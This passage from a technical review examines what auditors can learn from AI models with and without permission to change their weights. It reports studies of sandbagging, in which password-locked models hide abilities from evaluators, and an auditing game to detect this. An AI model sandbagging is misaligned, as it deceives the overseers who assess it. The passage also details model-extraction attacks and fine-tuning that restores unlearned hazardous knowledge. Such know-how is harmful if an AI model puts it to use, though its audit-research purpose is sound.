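In all of these experiments the researchers held the model themselves. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same training works when the model is on other people's computers. The researchers built the Petals system so that people without expensive hardware could use BLOOM, a freely available model with 176 billion weights. Storing those weights takes 352 gigabytes, and full fine-tuning would need almost 3 terabytes of processor memory.

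Volunteers run servers that each hold several consecutive layers of BLOOM. The client's computer holds the embeddings, which make up less than 3 percent of the model's weights, and anything the client is training. The client trains a prompt for sorting texts into categories as follows.

1. The client looks up the embeddings of a text, puts the trainable vectors in front and sends everything to the first server.
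2. The servers run their layers in turn, and the client receives the final activations.
3. The client passes these through a small classifier of their own and computes the error.
4. The gradient travels back through the servers in reverse order. Each server converts the gradient for its outputs into the gradient for its inputs and leaves its weights as they were.
5. The client uses the gradient that comes back to update the trainable vectors, and updates the classifier as well.

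The client and server must split the work in the same way to train p in the one-weight model's input. The client sends 3 and the server returns 6. The client then computes the gradient, −3, and sends it to the server, which multiplies it by 2 and returns −6. The client uses this result to move p to 0.6.

Because no server updates its weights, many clients can train for different purposes on the same servers at the same time. The servers handle a client's trained vectors exactly like other activations. Clients can also insert their own modules between blocks of layers, and publish what they have trained so that others can use it with the same model.

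Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues measured the speed of this training in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), using three servers, each with one 80-gigabyte A100 processor. With 16 trained vectors and batches of 32 texts of 128 tokens, prompt tuning processed 273 tokens per second in the forward pass and 83 in the backward pass. One update therefore took about 65 seconds, and a thousand would take 18 hours. Prefix tuning, which trains several times as many values, took about 89 seconds per update. The client ran on eight ordinary processor cores, and adding a graphics processor made no visible difference. For training on next-token prediction, however, a client without a graphics processor was 5 to 10 times slower, because it had to score each of BLOOM's 250,880 possible tokens itself.

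They also ran BLOOM on 14 smaller servers in homes and university laboratories across Europe and North America. Forward passes on large batches reached 179 tokens per second, compared with 254 on the three A100 servers. All these figures measure speed, not how well the trained prompts worked.

Petals keeps the weights on its servers fixed so that clients do not interfere with one another, not to protect BLOOM from modification, since anyone can download the model and retrain it. But a developer who gave outsiders the same interface to a secret model would also be letting them fine-tune it. Clients could then be using versions of the model that behave quite differently, even if the developer checked the stored weights and found them unchanged.

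### What these methods cannot do

A client's adapter is useless without the host's model. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it can keep the result indefinitely, whereas a Petals client with a trained prompt loses the prompt's benefit when the servers shut down. The adapter also works only with the model version it was trained on, because a retrained model may use its activations differently. Borzunov and colleagues suggest labelling published adapters with that version.

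The client also needs to write values into the run. If a host returns gradients but accepts only text, the client can calculate how a trained prompt should change but cannot submit it. The client can still use the gradients to search for text with a similar effect. They can also apply a trained classifier to the final activations, or adjust the output probabilities before choosing each token, since both methods work when the host accepts only text.

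Some of these methods are less expressive than fine-tuning even with full permission to write. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves this for a single-layer transformer, the transformer being the standard design for language models. It constructs a dataset of two examples that share a token, for which prompt tuning cannot make the fixed layer produce both correct outputs, however many vectors are trained. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) cites a paper by Petrov, Torr and Bibi whose title suggests a more optimistic view, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*. A universal approximator can come arbitrarily close to any function in some broad class. The two claims are compatible, because a prompt might be able to do almost anything with one transformer and fail at a simple task with another.

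*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a network trained to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%. In the new task, each coin has one of only two possible chances of heads. A written prompt can only supply earlier flips, which make the network's predictions fit a single bias more and more closely, so no written prompt can make it expect one of two separate biases. Trained vectors did better than written prompts but could not produce the best predictions for this task either. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it can change how the network processes each flip.

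Editing the residual stream has a different limit, which Adila and colleagues explain with a simplified layer that outputs x + F(x), its input plus something it computes. If F(x) equals x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, the layer turns 3 into 6 and leaves −3 unchanged. Fine-tuning can double F, so that 3 becomes 9 and −3 still stays the same. An edit that multiplies the layer's output by 1.5 also turns the 6 into 9, but it turns −3 into −4.5, because it acts on the sum and cannot change x and F(x) separately. Fine-tuning F's output weights, however, cannot change the x that passes straight through. Training both kinds of change together sometimes beat training either alone, by up to 3.8 percentage points.

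These limits apply mostly to teaching a model something its original training did not prepare it for. They protect less against outsiders who want to bring back an ability that safety training only suppressed.

### Three readings of a no-modification rule

An agreement that a client "may not modify the model" could be read in at least three ways. It could require the stored weights to stay the same. It could forbid altering any run of the model, even temporarily. Or it could forbid the client from deriving an altered model by any method, wherever the altered parts are stored. The table applies each reading to three things a client might do.

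| | Stored weights must stay the same | No run may be altered | No altered model may be derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation editing | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear: depends on whether the client keeps and reuses the edit |
| Client-held adapter | Allowed | Forbidden, unless it acts after the last layer | Forbidden |
| Long written prompt | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear without an exception for text |

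A rule against changing stored weights protects the host's copy, and the host can check compliance by comparing files. The rule suits a service like Petals, where one client's training must not affect another's. It doesn't protect a developer who fears harmful versions of its model, because a client can make the model behave like one without breaking the rule.

A rule against altered runs forbids most client-held adapters, but also experiments in which researchers switch off a component or copy activations from one run to another. It is unclear whether the rule covers trained prompts. They enter the model where text normally does, and the servers in Petals treat them as ordinary input, but no text could produce them. Bucknall and Trager would count them as modification, because their definition includes changes to embeddings. Their definition also includes inserting custom functions, which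 covers an adapter between two layers. It does not clearly cover the client who receives a 6 and multiplies it by 1.45 on their own machine, because the run has already ended.

The ban on deriving an altered model would probably permit a researcher to add a steering vector once, record the effect and delete the vector. It does cover a client who saves the vector and adds it to every run, because that client would effectively have a model with a different bias term.

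Long prompts are the hardest case for this reading. A prompt with hundreds of worked examples can teach a model a new task for as long as the prompt remains in place. Adila and colleagues cite research that interprets such learning as implicit fine-tuning, including 2025 work by Dherin and colleagues suggesting that the implied weight change has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Taken literally, a ban on every route to an altered model could therefore stop an evaluator from giving the model examples, which even ordinary chat users may do. The parties could avoid this by exempting written text and forbidding trained vectors.

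"Any route" would also include reconstructing the weights from the values the host returns and fine-tuning the reconstruction. In the one-weight model, a client who sends back the gradient −3 and receives −6 can work out with a single division that the weight is 2.

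## Can the weights be worked out from activations and gradients?

A client who has worked out that the host's weight is 2 can train their own copy without the host. A rule against changing the host's copy therefore stops clients from fine-tuning the model only if they cannot work out its weights from the values the host returns.

### Solving for a matrix

A single division is enough to find one weight, but a layer with several inputs mixes their effects. Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and no bias, and a client records two runs. The input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 7), and the input (1, −1) gives (−1, −1).

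Call the weights in the first row a and b. The first output was a + b = 3 in one run and a − b = −1 in the other, so a = 1 and b = 2. For the second row, c + d = 7 and c − d = −1, so c = 3 and d = 4. The matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). In general, if the inputs are the columns of X and the outputs are the columns of Y, then

Y = WX, and so W = YX⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the inputs are independent, that is, if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A layer with n inputs needs n independent observations, or n + 1 if it has a bias, regardless of how many outputs it has. Each token supplies one observation, so a text of about 3,000 words could in principle be enough for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

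Gradients give equations of the same kind. If a client sends the output gradient (1, 0) back through this layer, the input gradient is (1, 2), which is the first row of the matrix. Weight gradients also help, because each is the product of an activation and an output gradient.

Activations from real text make the problem harder because they are correlated. If the second input had been (2, 2), the output would have been (6, 14), and the client would have learned nothing new. Similar inputs make small errors matter more. With the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), the first number in the output should be 3 for the first input and 2.8 for the second. If noise or rounding turns the 2.8 into 2.85, the client calculates a first row of (1.5, 1.5) instead of (1, 2). With the original inputs, an error of the same size gives (1.025, 1.975), and a client who knew that the weights were whole numbers could round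 this to the right answer. More observations average out random errors, but the client still can't learn how the layer treats a direction in which its inputs never vary.

Many layers then apply a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A client who sees only the result gets (0, 0) instead of (−1, −1), and learns only that neither output was positive. If the host also returns the values from before the ReLU, the equations are as easy to solve as they were without it. The difficulty of reconstructing the weights therefore depends a great deal on where in the model the host lets clients read values.

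### Recovering models from gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) considers a company that keeps its model secret but explains its decisions by returning gradients, which indicate, for example, how much each pixel of an image mattered. For a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the list of weights, so one query is enough to recover the model.

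They also proved that, for a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units, a number of gradient queries proportional to h log h is very likely to be enough to recover a network that computes exactly the same function. This number does not depend on how many inputs the network has, whereas a client who sees only outputs needs more queries by a factor of roughly the number of inputs. The method works because the network is linear within any region of inputs where the same units are active, and at the border of a region its gradient jumps by an amount that depends on a single unit's weights. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a weighted sum of the other units' weights.

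For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained substitutes to match the original's outputs and gradients, which copies its behaviour rather than its weights. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the substitute reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only outputs. For ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over several noisy copies of the input, a common way of making explanations clearer, gave almost no protection. They tested this on models they had trained themselves, and the explanation service was hypothetical, so no provider needed to fix anything.

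### The last layer of a commercial model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that providers had to respond to. The last step of a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The model's width, h, is the number of activations it has for each token, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h lists. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths of 4,096 to 8,192. Once a client has collected more than h responses, further ones are weighted sums of those already collected. The number of independent responses gives the width, and the responses also determine the matrix, though not completely.

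Carlini and colleagues could recover the last layer's weight matrix only up to an unknown h × h transformation, where h is the length of the final activation vector. Different combinations of the last layer and the layers before it can produce the same outputs, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 1 and then by 6. A client with access to the final activations would have both the matrix's inputs and its outputs, and could solve for it directly.

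OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the remaining scores. For OpenAI's ada model, finding the width of 1,024 cost \$1 and recovering the matrix cost \$4. For babbage, with a width of 2,048, the costs were \$2 and \$12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues found only the widths, for \$200 and \$800, and estimated that recovering the matrices would cost \$2,000 and \$8,000. OpenAI, which had given permission for the tests, confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Afterwards, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

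The method also worked on openly available models that compute with 16-bit numbers, so ordinary rounding did not prevent it. But the last layer is a small part of a model, with about 262 million of the 65 billion weights (0.4 percent) in one LLaMA model. Carlini and colleagues knew of no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below.

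### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues listed the reasons earlier methods for recovering whole networks did not work on commercial language models. The methods relied on tiny changes to the input, which are impossible with tokens. They worked for ReLU but not for other nonlinear functions, and could not handle components such as attention. Language models were also far larger than any network recovered before, and their APIs returned outputs with limited precision.

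An interface that accepts edited activations removes the first of these obstacles, because a client can change an activation by any amount. Later research has weakened some of the others. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) recovered much deeper ReLU networks than earlier attacks could. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), Hasan and Vassilev dealt with two of the smooth functions that transformers commonly use in place of ReLU.

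Hasan and Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assumed a client who knows a model's design, can feed chosen vectors into one of its MLPs and sees only the vectors that come out. They tested this on small image classifiers with a width of 64. Using 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the rows in the MLP's first matrix with an average alignment of 0.92 for one function and 0.94 for the other, where 1 is perfect. They then used 12,000 more queries to fit the remaining weights, and put the reconstructed MLP into the original classifier. The classifier gave the same answer as it had with the original MLP on 93 and 95 percent of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise hindered the attack until they changed the spacing of their queries, which brought the alignment back to 0.92 and 0.91.

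The number of queries grows with the square of the width, so the same method would need about 33.6 million queries for one MLP at a width of 4,096. Hasan and Vassilev did not try it on a language model. A client who could read the activations on both sides of each matrix would need only a few thousand varied observations for the first matrix, and would not have to choose the inputs.

Work on attention is so far mainly theoretical. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that a client can recover a simplified attention component with one head, meaning one set of attention weights, from a number of queries proportional to the square of the width. Recovery is still possible when the outputs contain small errors. Language models use many heads, and with many heads different weights can give identical outputs for every input, so a client can't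 tell from the outputs which weights the host has. This protects the model less than it protects the exact weights, because any equivalent set would make a working copy. According to *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), attackers in practice aim for an equivalent network.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) makes a similar point about directions in which a layer's inputs never vary. In a toy model where the inputs vary in only 8 of 64 directions, 1,792 of the 2,048 values in one matrix cannot be determined, because changing them leaves every output the same. Khilar concludes that the attack stops at the last layer because of such gaps, rather than the lack of a better method. The toy model does not establish this for real models. The gaps also would not matter to someone who wanted to use the copy on the same kinds of input, since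 any values would give the same outputs.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the efficient attacks on ReLU networks typically need models whose internal arithmetic uses 64-bit numbers, and do not apply to the larger 16-bit networks it studies. Rounding only the values a host returns is a weaker defense. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports that restricting output precision does not generally prevent extraction, so a host whose model computes at high precision should not rely on rounding its replies to protect the weights.

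None of these experiments rebuilt a whole language model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights, which fairly summarizes what attackers have managed from outputs. A client who can record activations throughout the model has a much easier problem, and their main difficulty may be the amount of data. Nobody can recover more information than they receive, and even a rough copy of a model with 70 billion weights, at 4 bits per weight, is 35 gigabytes. This is one reason for a host to limit how much data it returns. The limit protects less if the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the client already has most of the information.

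### Withholding the weights

Casper and colleagues wrote that a ban on sharing weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prevent reconstruction. It is not necessary because sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant security risk. The attack on ada and babbage supports this, since even a complete last layer was of little use alone. The developer must still withhold most of the weights. Bucknall and Trager's permission to inspect a model covers its parameters, and a client who may read all of them has no need to reconstruct them.

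Banning a host from returning the weights is not enough to keep them secret, because other values can reveal them. One example is the product of a weight and the activation that enters it. If the host returns every such product separately, along with the activations, the client can calculate each weight by division after a single run, unless the activation was zero.

One proposal would let developers object to particular requests from auditors and have someone adjudicate. The adjudicator would have to consider requests together. In the two-by-two example, a list of the layer's inputs alone reveals nothing about its weights, and neither does a list of its outputs alone, but two auditors who had each received one of the lists could combine them and solve for the matrix.

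### Activations, averages and probe scores

*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use a model's explanations, concludes from Milli and colleagues' work that the information in an explanation matters more than whether the system counts as a black box. The same is true of the values an inspect-only client receives. The table compares four kinds of these values for a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

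| What the host returns | Values per 1,000 tokens | What the client can learn about the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| All activations entering and leaving the layer | 8,192,000 | All of it, from about 4,096 varied tokens |
| Averages of those activations over 1,000 tokens | 8,192 | All of it, from about 4,096 varied batches of text |
| A fixed probe's score for each output vector | 1,000 | At most one combination of its rows, if the client also knows the inputs |
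| The same probe's yes-or-no verdicts | 1,000 | Less than from the scores |

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that someone with the raw activations from one layer can also reconstruct the exact prompt. This matters if an auditor runs tests on confidential data that only the host may read, because anyone given the activations could recover that data.

Averages of a layer's inputs and outputs can still reveal information about its weights, because averaging preserves linear relationships. In the earlier example, the average input is (1, 0) and the average output is (1, 3), which is the first column of the matrix. Averages give fewer equations than single tokens for the same amount of text, and they vary less, so noise causes larger errors. Other statistics can reveal more. If a host returned full tables of how the layer's inputs vary together and how its outputs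 vary with its inputs, the two tables could determine the whole matrix.

A probe's score reveals much less, as long as the host chooses the probe and keeps it fixed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If clients can supply their own probes, a client can set the weight to 1 for the first activation and 0 for all the others, and the score is then the first activation itself. Running 4,096 such probes on the same text, one for each activation, returns the complete vector for every token.

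## What can an auditor not find out without changing the weights?

An auditor with full inspect-only access can run every test an ordinary user can, and can also read activations and compute gradients. They cannot train the model and test it again, which is one of the most effective ways to find abilities that a model does not normally show. A host that returns only a probe's scores reveals little about the model's weights, but the scores may still help an auditor.

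### Methods by permission

The table sorts the main audit methods by the permission they need.

| Permission | Method | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading internals | Probe | Tests whether a small trained model can predict some property from the activations |
| Reading internals | Sparse autoencoder | Trains a separate network to break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once, which are often easier to interpret |
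| Reading internals | Attribution | Uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input or the model contributed to an output |
| Editing activations | Ablation | Switches off a component to see what it contributes |
| Editing activations | Patching | Copies activations from one run into another to find the components responsible for a difference |
| Editing activations | Steering | Adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour |
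| Changing weights | Fine-tuning for elicitation | Trains the model on a few good answers and checks whether its test results rise sharply |
| Changing weights | Custom error measure | Trains the model with a measure of error that the auditor has written, for example to reward one kind of behaviour |
| Changing weights | Added noise | Adds random numbers to the weights and checks whether results improve, which may mean that the noise disrupted deliberate underperformance |
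| Changing weights | Self-describing copy | Trains a copy of the model to take in activations and answer questions about them in words |

A probe can show that the activations contain a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) explains that an evaluator can test this by erasing the information from the activations and seeing whether the model behaves differently. An auditor who may read the model's internals but not edit them has to estimate such effects from gradients.

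An auditor can also use gradients to estimate the effect of changing the weights. In the one-weight model, with an input of 3 and a right answer of 9, the error is 4.5 and the weight's gradient is −9. Raising the weight by 0.09 should change the error by about −9 × 0.09 = −0.81, and the real change is −0.77. But for a rise of 0.9 the estimate is −8.1, which is impossible because the error cannot fall by more than 4.5. Gradients therefore let an auditor predict the effect of a very small update, but someone has to train the model to find out the effect of longer training.

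The self-describing copy is an unusual case because the model under audit doesn't change. The auditor still needs a copy they are allowed to train, so a rule against deriving any altered model would forbid the method, even though the copy's only use would be to read activations.

Reading can sometimes support a conclusion that no amount of testing could. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' biases. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers differently when users say they are conservative or liberal. Tests can produce examples of this, but a run of tests without any examples proves little. If no classifier can tell from the model's internals which of the two the user said, that is much better evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. (It depends on how good the classifiers are, since a better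 one might find the information.)

### What researchers needed in 2023

The 66 safety papers that Bucknall and Trager collected in April 2023 indicate which kinds of research used these permissions at the time. Nineteen were about alignment, here meaning work to make models more honest, more helpful or otherwise closer to what users want, and almost three-quarters of these involved fine-tuning. The 25 interpretability papers used internals the most, and involved reading or modifying activations slightly more often than other internals. The 15 evaluation papers usually required only outputs, often from several related models. Five of the six papers that relied on an API alone were evaluations. The other seven papers, on how well models handle unusual or hostile inputs, involved fine-tuning more often than the evaluation and interpretability papers did.

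These counts show what access researchers used, which may be less than they needed. A researcher who could not get permission to fine-tune a closed model would not have written a paper that depended on doing so. The review also started from the publications of five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Of the 37 papers by industry researchers, 26 studied models their own organisations had built.

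Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly at universities, said that access determined which projects they took on. One wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning but had no practical way to fine-tune them. Inspecting the models would not have helped, because the project was about fine-tuning itself.

Researchers who evaluated models were less constrained. One still saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in tests that use only inputs and outputs, although some said they also needed fine-tuning to measure abilities that a model shows only afterwards. But an interpretability researcher said "you'd need everything". The interviewees disagreed about whether a host could support interpretability work without revealing the model's activations or weights. One thought researchers could map where in a model certain processing happens without seeing either.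 Another replied that even this would reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of its components.

Interviewees agreed that interpretability was at an early stage, and one was fairly sure that none of it could yet support confident claims about safety. Another said that none of the techniques were computationally practical for the largest models, but that is now out of date. Tlaie and Farrell cite later work that applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

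### Knowledge that training was meant to remove

Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. An auditor then has to find out whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon, and saved eight versions of the model for each method. They also included a model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

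They then tried 11 ways of bringing the knowledge back and measured the results with multiple-choice questions. Five of the attacks searched for text to add to the prompt, and two altered embeddings or activations. The other four changed the weights by removing some of them, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, or fine-tuning on biology papers with either LoRA or full training.

The original model answered 70 percent of the questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method was applied, it answered 26 percent correctly, about the same as guessing. Adding text to the prompt raised the score to 28 percent at most, so an auditor who relied on prompts would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the activations or weights raised the score to 66 percent.

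The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the best added text on 64 of the 65 models. It matched or beat a private method from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60. None of the fine-tuning took more than 16 updates or 128 examples, and a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One unlearning method, TAR, mostly withstood fine-tuning, but its models had trouble writing fluently.

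An auditor with inspect-only access could have run all five text attacks, including the two that use the model's gradients to choose the text. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning finds suppressed knowledge that prompts miss, even when gradients help choose the prompts. It doesn't fully separate the effect of changing weights from that of reading internals, because Che and colleagues did not try to detect the knowledge with a probe. They also used only one original model.

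### Abilities that a model hides

A model might also do worse on a test than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). The researchers can use the password to check what a model can do, but an evaluator who doesn't know it has to find another way. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring out the hidden abilities, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow range of tasks. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

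Hofstätter and colleagues compared several such methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning. Steering edits activations rather than weights, but Le and colleagues suspected that it had failed because adding a vector was the wrong kind of activation edit.

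Adding a vector moves the activations by a fixed amount, wherever they start. Le and colleagues instead set the activations' value along a direction r to a chosen number t:

h′ = h − (r · h) r + t r

In the earlier example with two outputs, the activations were (5, 10), r was (0.6, 0.8), and the value along r was 11. Setting that value to 5 gives (1.4, 5.2), and setting it to 0 removes the direction. In the experiment, r came from comparing activations across about 40 pairs of runs, each with one honest run and one sandbagging run, and t came from the honest runs. The edit was made at five layers, chosen by testing.

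They tried this on 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. For five of these models, the table shows the percentage of the hidden ability that each method recovered on school science questions. Figures above 100 mean the model did better than it had with the password.

| Model | Setting the value to t | Fine-tuning | Removing the direction | Noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
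| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 102 | 34 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 92 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 |

Removing the direction often failed because the lock behaves like a switch. In the smallest Qwen model, the value along r was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached about 31, about 61 percent of the way from locked to unlocked, and then jumped. Removing the direction raised the value only to 0.

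This is a direct comparison between editing activations and changing weights, since both methods had to unlock the same models, and editing worked as well as fine-tuning. But fine-tuning needed correct answers, while editing needed examples of the model behaving honestly, which Le and colleagues got by using the password. Two to five pairs of runs were enough, though a real auditor may not have any. Without the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28 percent of the ability in a test on hazardous knowledge.

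The study also used the value along r as a probe for sandbagging, without editing the model. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, a direction found with school science questions scored about 1.0 at detecting sandbagging on questions about hazardous knowledge. It scored only 0.42 when the sandbagging had a different origin, such as a prompt instead of training. An auditor might therefore catch a sandbagging model just by reading its activations, if they already have examples of the same kind of sandbagging.

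Neither access to internals nor permission to change weights was enough to recover every model's hidden ability. Activation editing recovered 92 to 105 percent of it in some code-writing models, but only 39 percent in a general-purpose Qwen model. When Le and colleagues added circuit breaking, a defence that diverts a model's activations in every run, activation editing recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent.

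### An audit with and without training

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something, but the auditors did not know in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute with colleagues at Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging. The test builds on an earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which auditors searched for a model's hidden objective, and adds harmless models built to look suspicious.

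Two of the five models sandbagged. Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, imitated a much weaker Llama model on most tests unless it received a password. Oak started from the same model as Cedar but sandbagged only on hacking challenges. The harmless models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, or were weaker than their size suggested.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of working time and could read transcripts, vary prompts and use probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model's being a sandbagger. (They probably exaggerated, because to win they had to give the sandbaggers at least 90 percent.)

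| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly before fine-tuning and two afterwards. At first they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment, but they changed their minds after training it on a single correct answer from a stronger model and seeing its results rise sharply on several tests. Their judgment of Oak went from right to wrong because they had no time to train it on a hacking challenge, and training on other tests did not improve its hacking. Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on a hacking challenge, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

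This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of changing weights, because the same people judged the same models before and after they got permission. But they also had more time in the second phase, and one additional correct answer out of five could be luck. The change in their view of Cedar is better evidence because the reason for it is clear.

The first phase also does not show the limit of what an auditor can learn by reading a model's internals. The blue team trained probes to recognise deception, and these gave high scores for Cedar on many tests, more consistently than for any other model. But the team relied mainly on prompting because it did not trust the probes. It had some reason not to, since double negatives set off the probes in Baobab, a harmless model, and the final-layer probe for Oak failed its checks. The rules also barred the red team from training its models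 specifically to fool probes, a restriction that a dishonest developer would not follow.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models. They found some suspicious features, including one for acknowledging possibly incorrect information. But in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, so an auditor could easily have wrongly concluded that it was sandbagging too.

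They also tried adding noise to the weights. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9 percent on tests where a model was sandbagging and 4 percent on tests where it was not. That difference is too small to identify a sandbagger reliably. Noise recovered almost nothing in Le and colleagues' experiments either. Permission to change the weights therefore seems of little use without good demonstrations to train on.

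### Fine-tuning as evidence

Casper and colleagues want auditors to fine-tune models because others could do the same if a developer releases the weights, has them stolen or sells fine-tuning as a service. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand such changes, notes that LoRA and similar methods are making the changes easier. The argument is strong for a model that anyone can download, since the public will be able to do whatever the auditor did.

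The case for fine-tuning a model during an audit is weaker when the model stays on the developer's servers and customers cannot train it, because the auditor has arguably tested a model nobody will use. Che and colleagues reply with the engineering principle that a building should withstand several times its expected load. A prompt the auditors did not think of might also bring out an ability that fine-tuning reveals. Their data support this to some extent. They used each model's results under four attacks to predict how badly it would do against the best text attack, which was not among the four. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 when all four were text attacks and 0.83 when some were attacks on activations or weights, which is a modest improvement. They found no reliable correlation in a smaller experiment with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests.

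The reply also applies only to questions about what a model is able to do. Fine-tuning may make a model more or less honest, so a fine-tuned version may not show whether the deployed model misleads its users. Reading the deployed model's activations is more relevant to that question, even though today's probes are unreliable.

Another objection is that fine-tuning may teach an ability instead of revealing it. Bucknall and Trager point out that fine-tuning matters most to evaluators if it extracts what a model learned in its original training. The auditing game shows how hard it is to tell which has happened. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the password had unlocked only 13. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Several models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses,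 because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves in the demonstration.

Auditors can reduce this problem by training on very little. Che and colleagues probably did not teach a model much biology in a single update. Auditors can also train on one test and measure the results on another, where memorised answers don't help. After training on one science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking challenges. But the blue team's harmless reference model also improved by 10 points on a reasoning test after training on a programming task. And Oak, which was sandbagging, did not improve on hacking after training on other tests.

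How much it matters whether a model was hiding an ability or learned it quickly depends on what the developer will do with the answer. If a model can do something dangerous after training on one example, a developer who plans to release the weights has to guard against it either way. But someone who wants to know whether the model was deceiving its evaluators needs to tell the two apart. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging, but are less confident about using it to detect sandbagging.

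Altered copies can also be dangerous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who can fine-tune a model may learn how to bypass its safeguards, and that this knowledge could leak. A malicious evaluator could use a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, to prepare a cyberattack. The paper concludes that developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use.

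A developer could also make the helpful-only version itself and let evaluators send it prompts, so that they never need to change any weights. This would help them measure abilities that a model openly refuses to use, but it may not expose sandbagging. The blue team trained Cedar and Oak to stop refusing, and the refusals almost disappeared, but their test results mostly got worse. (In earlier studies such training had worked, often with examples much closer to the tests.)

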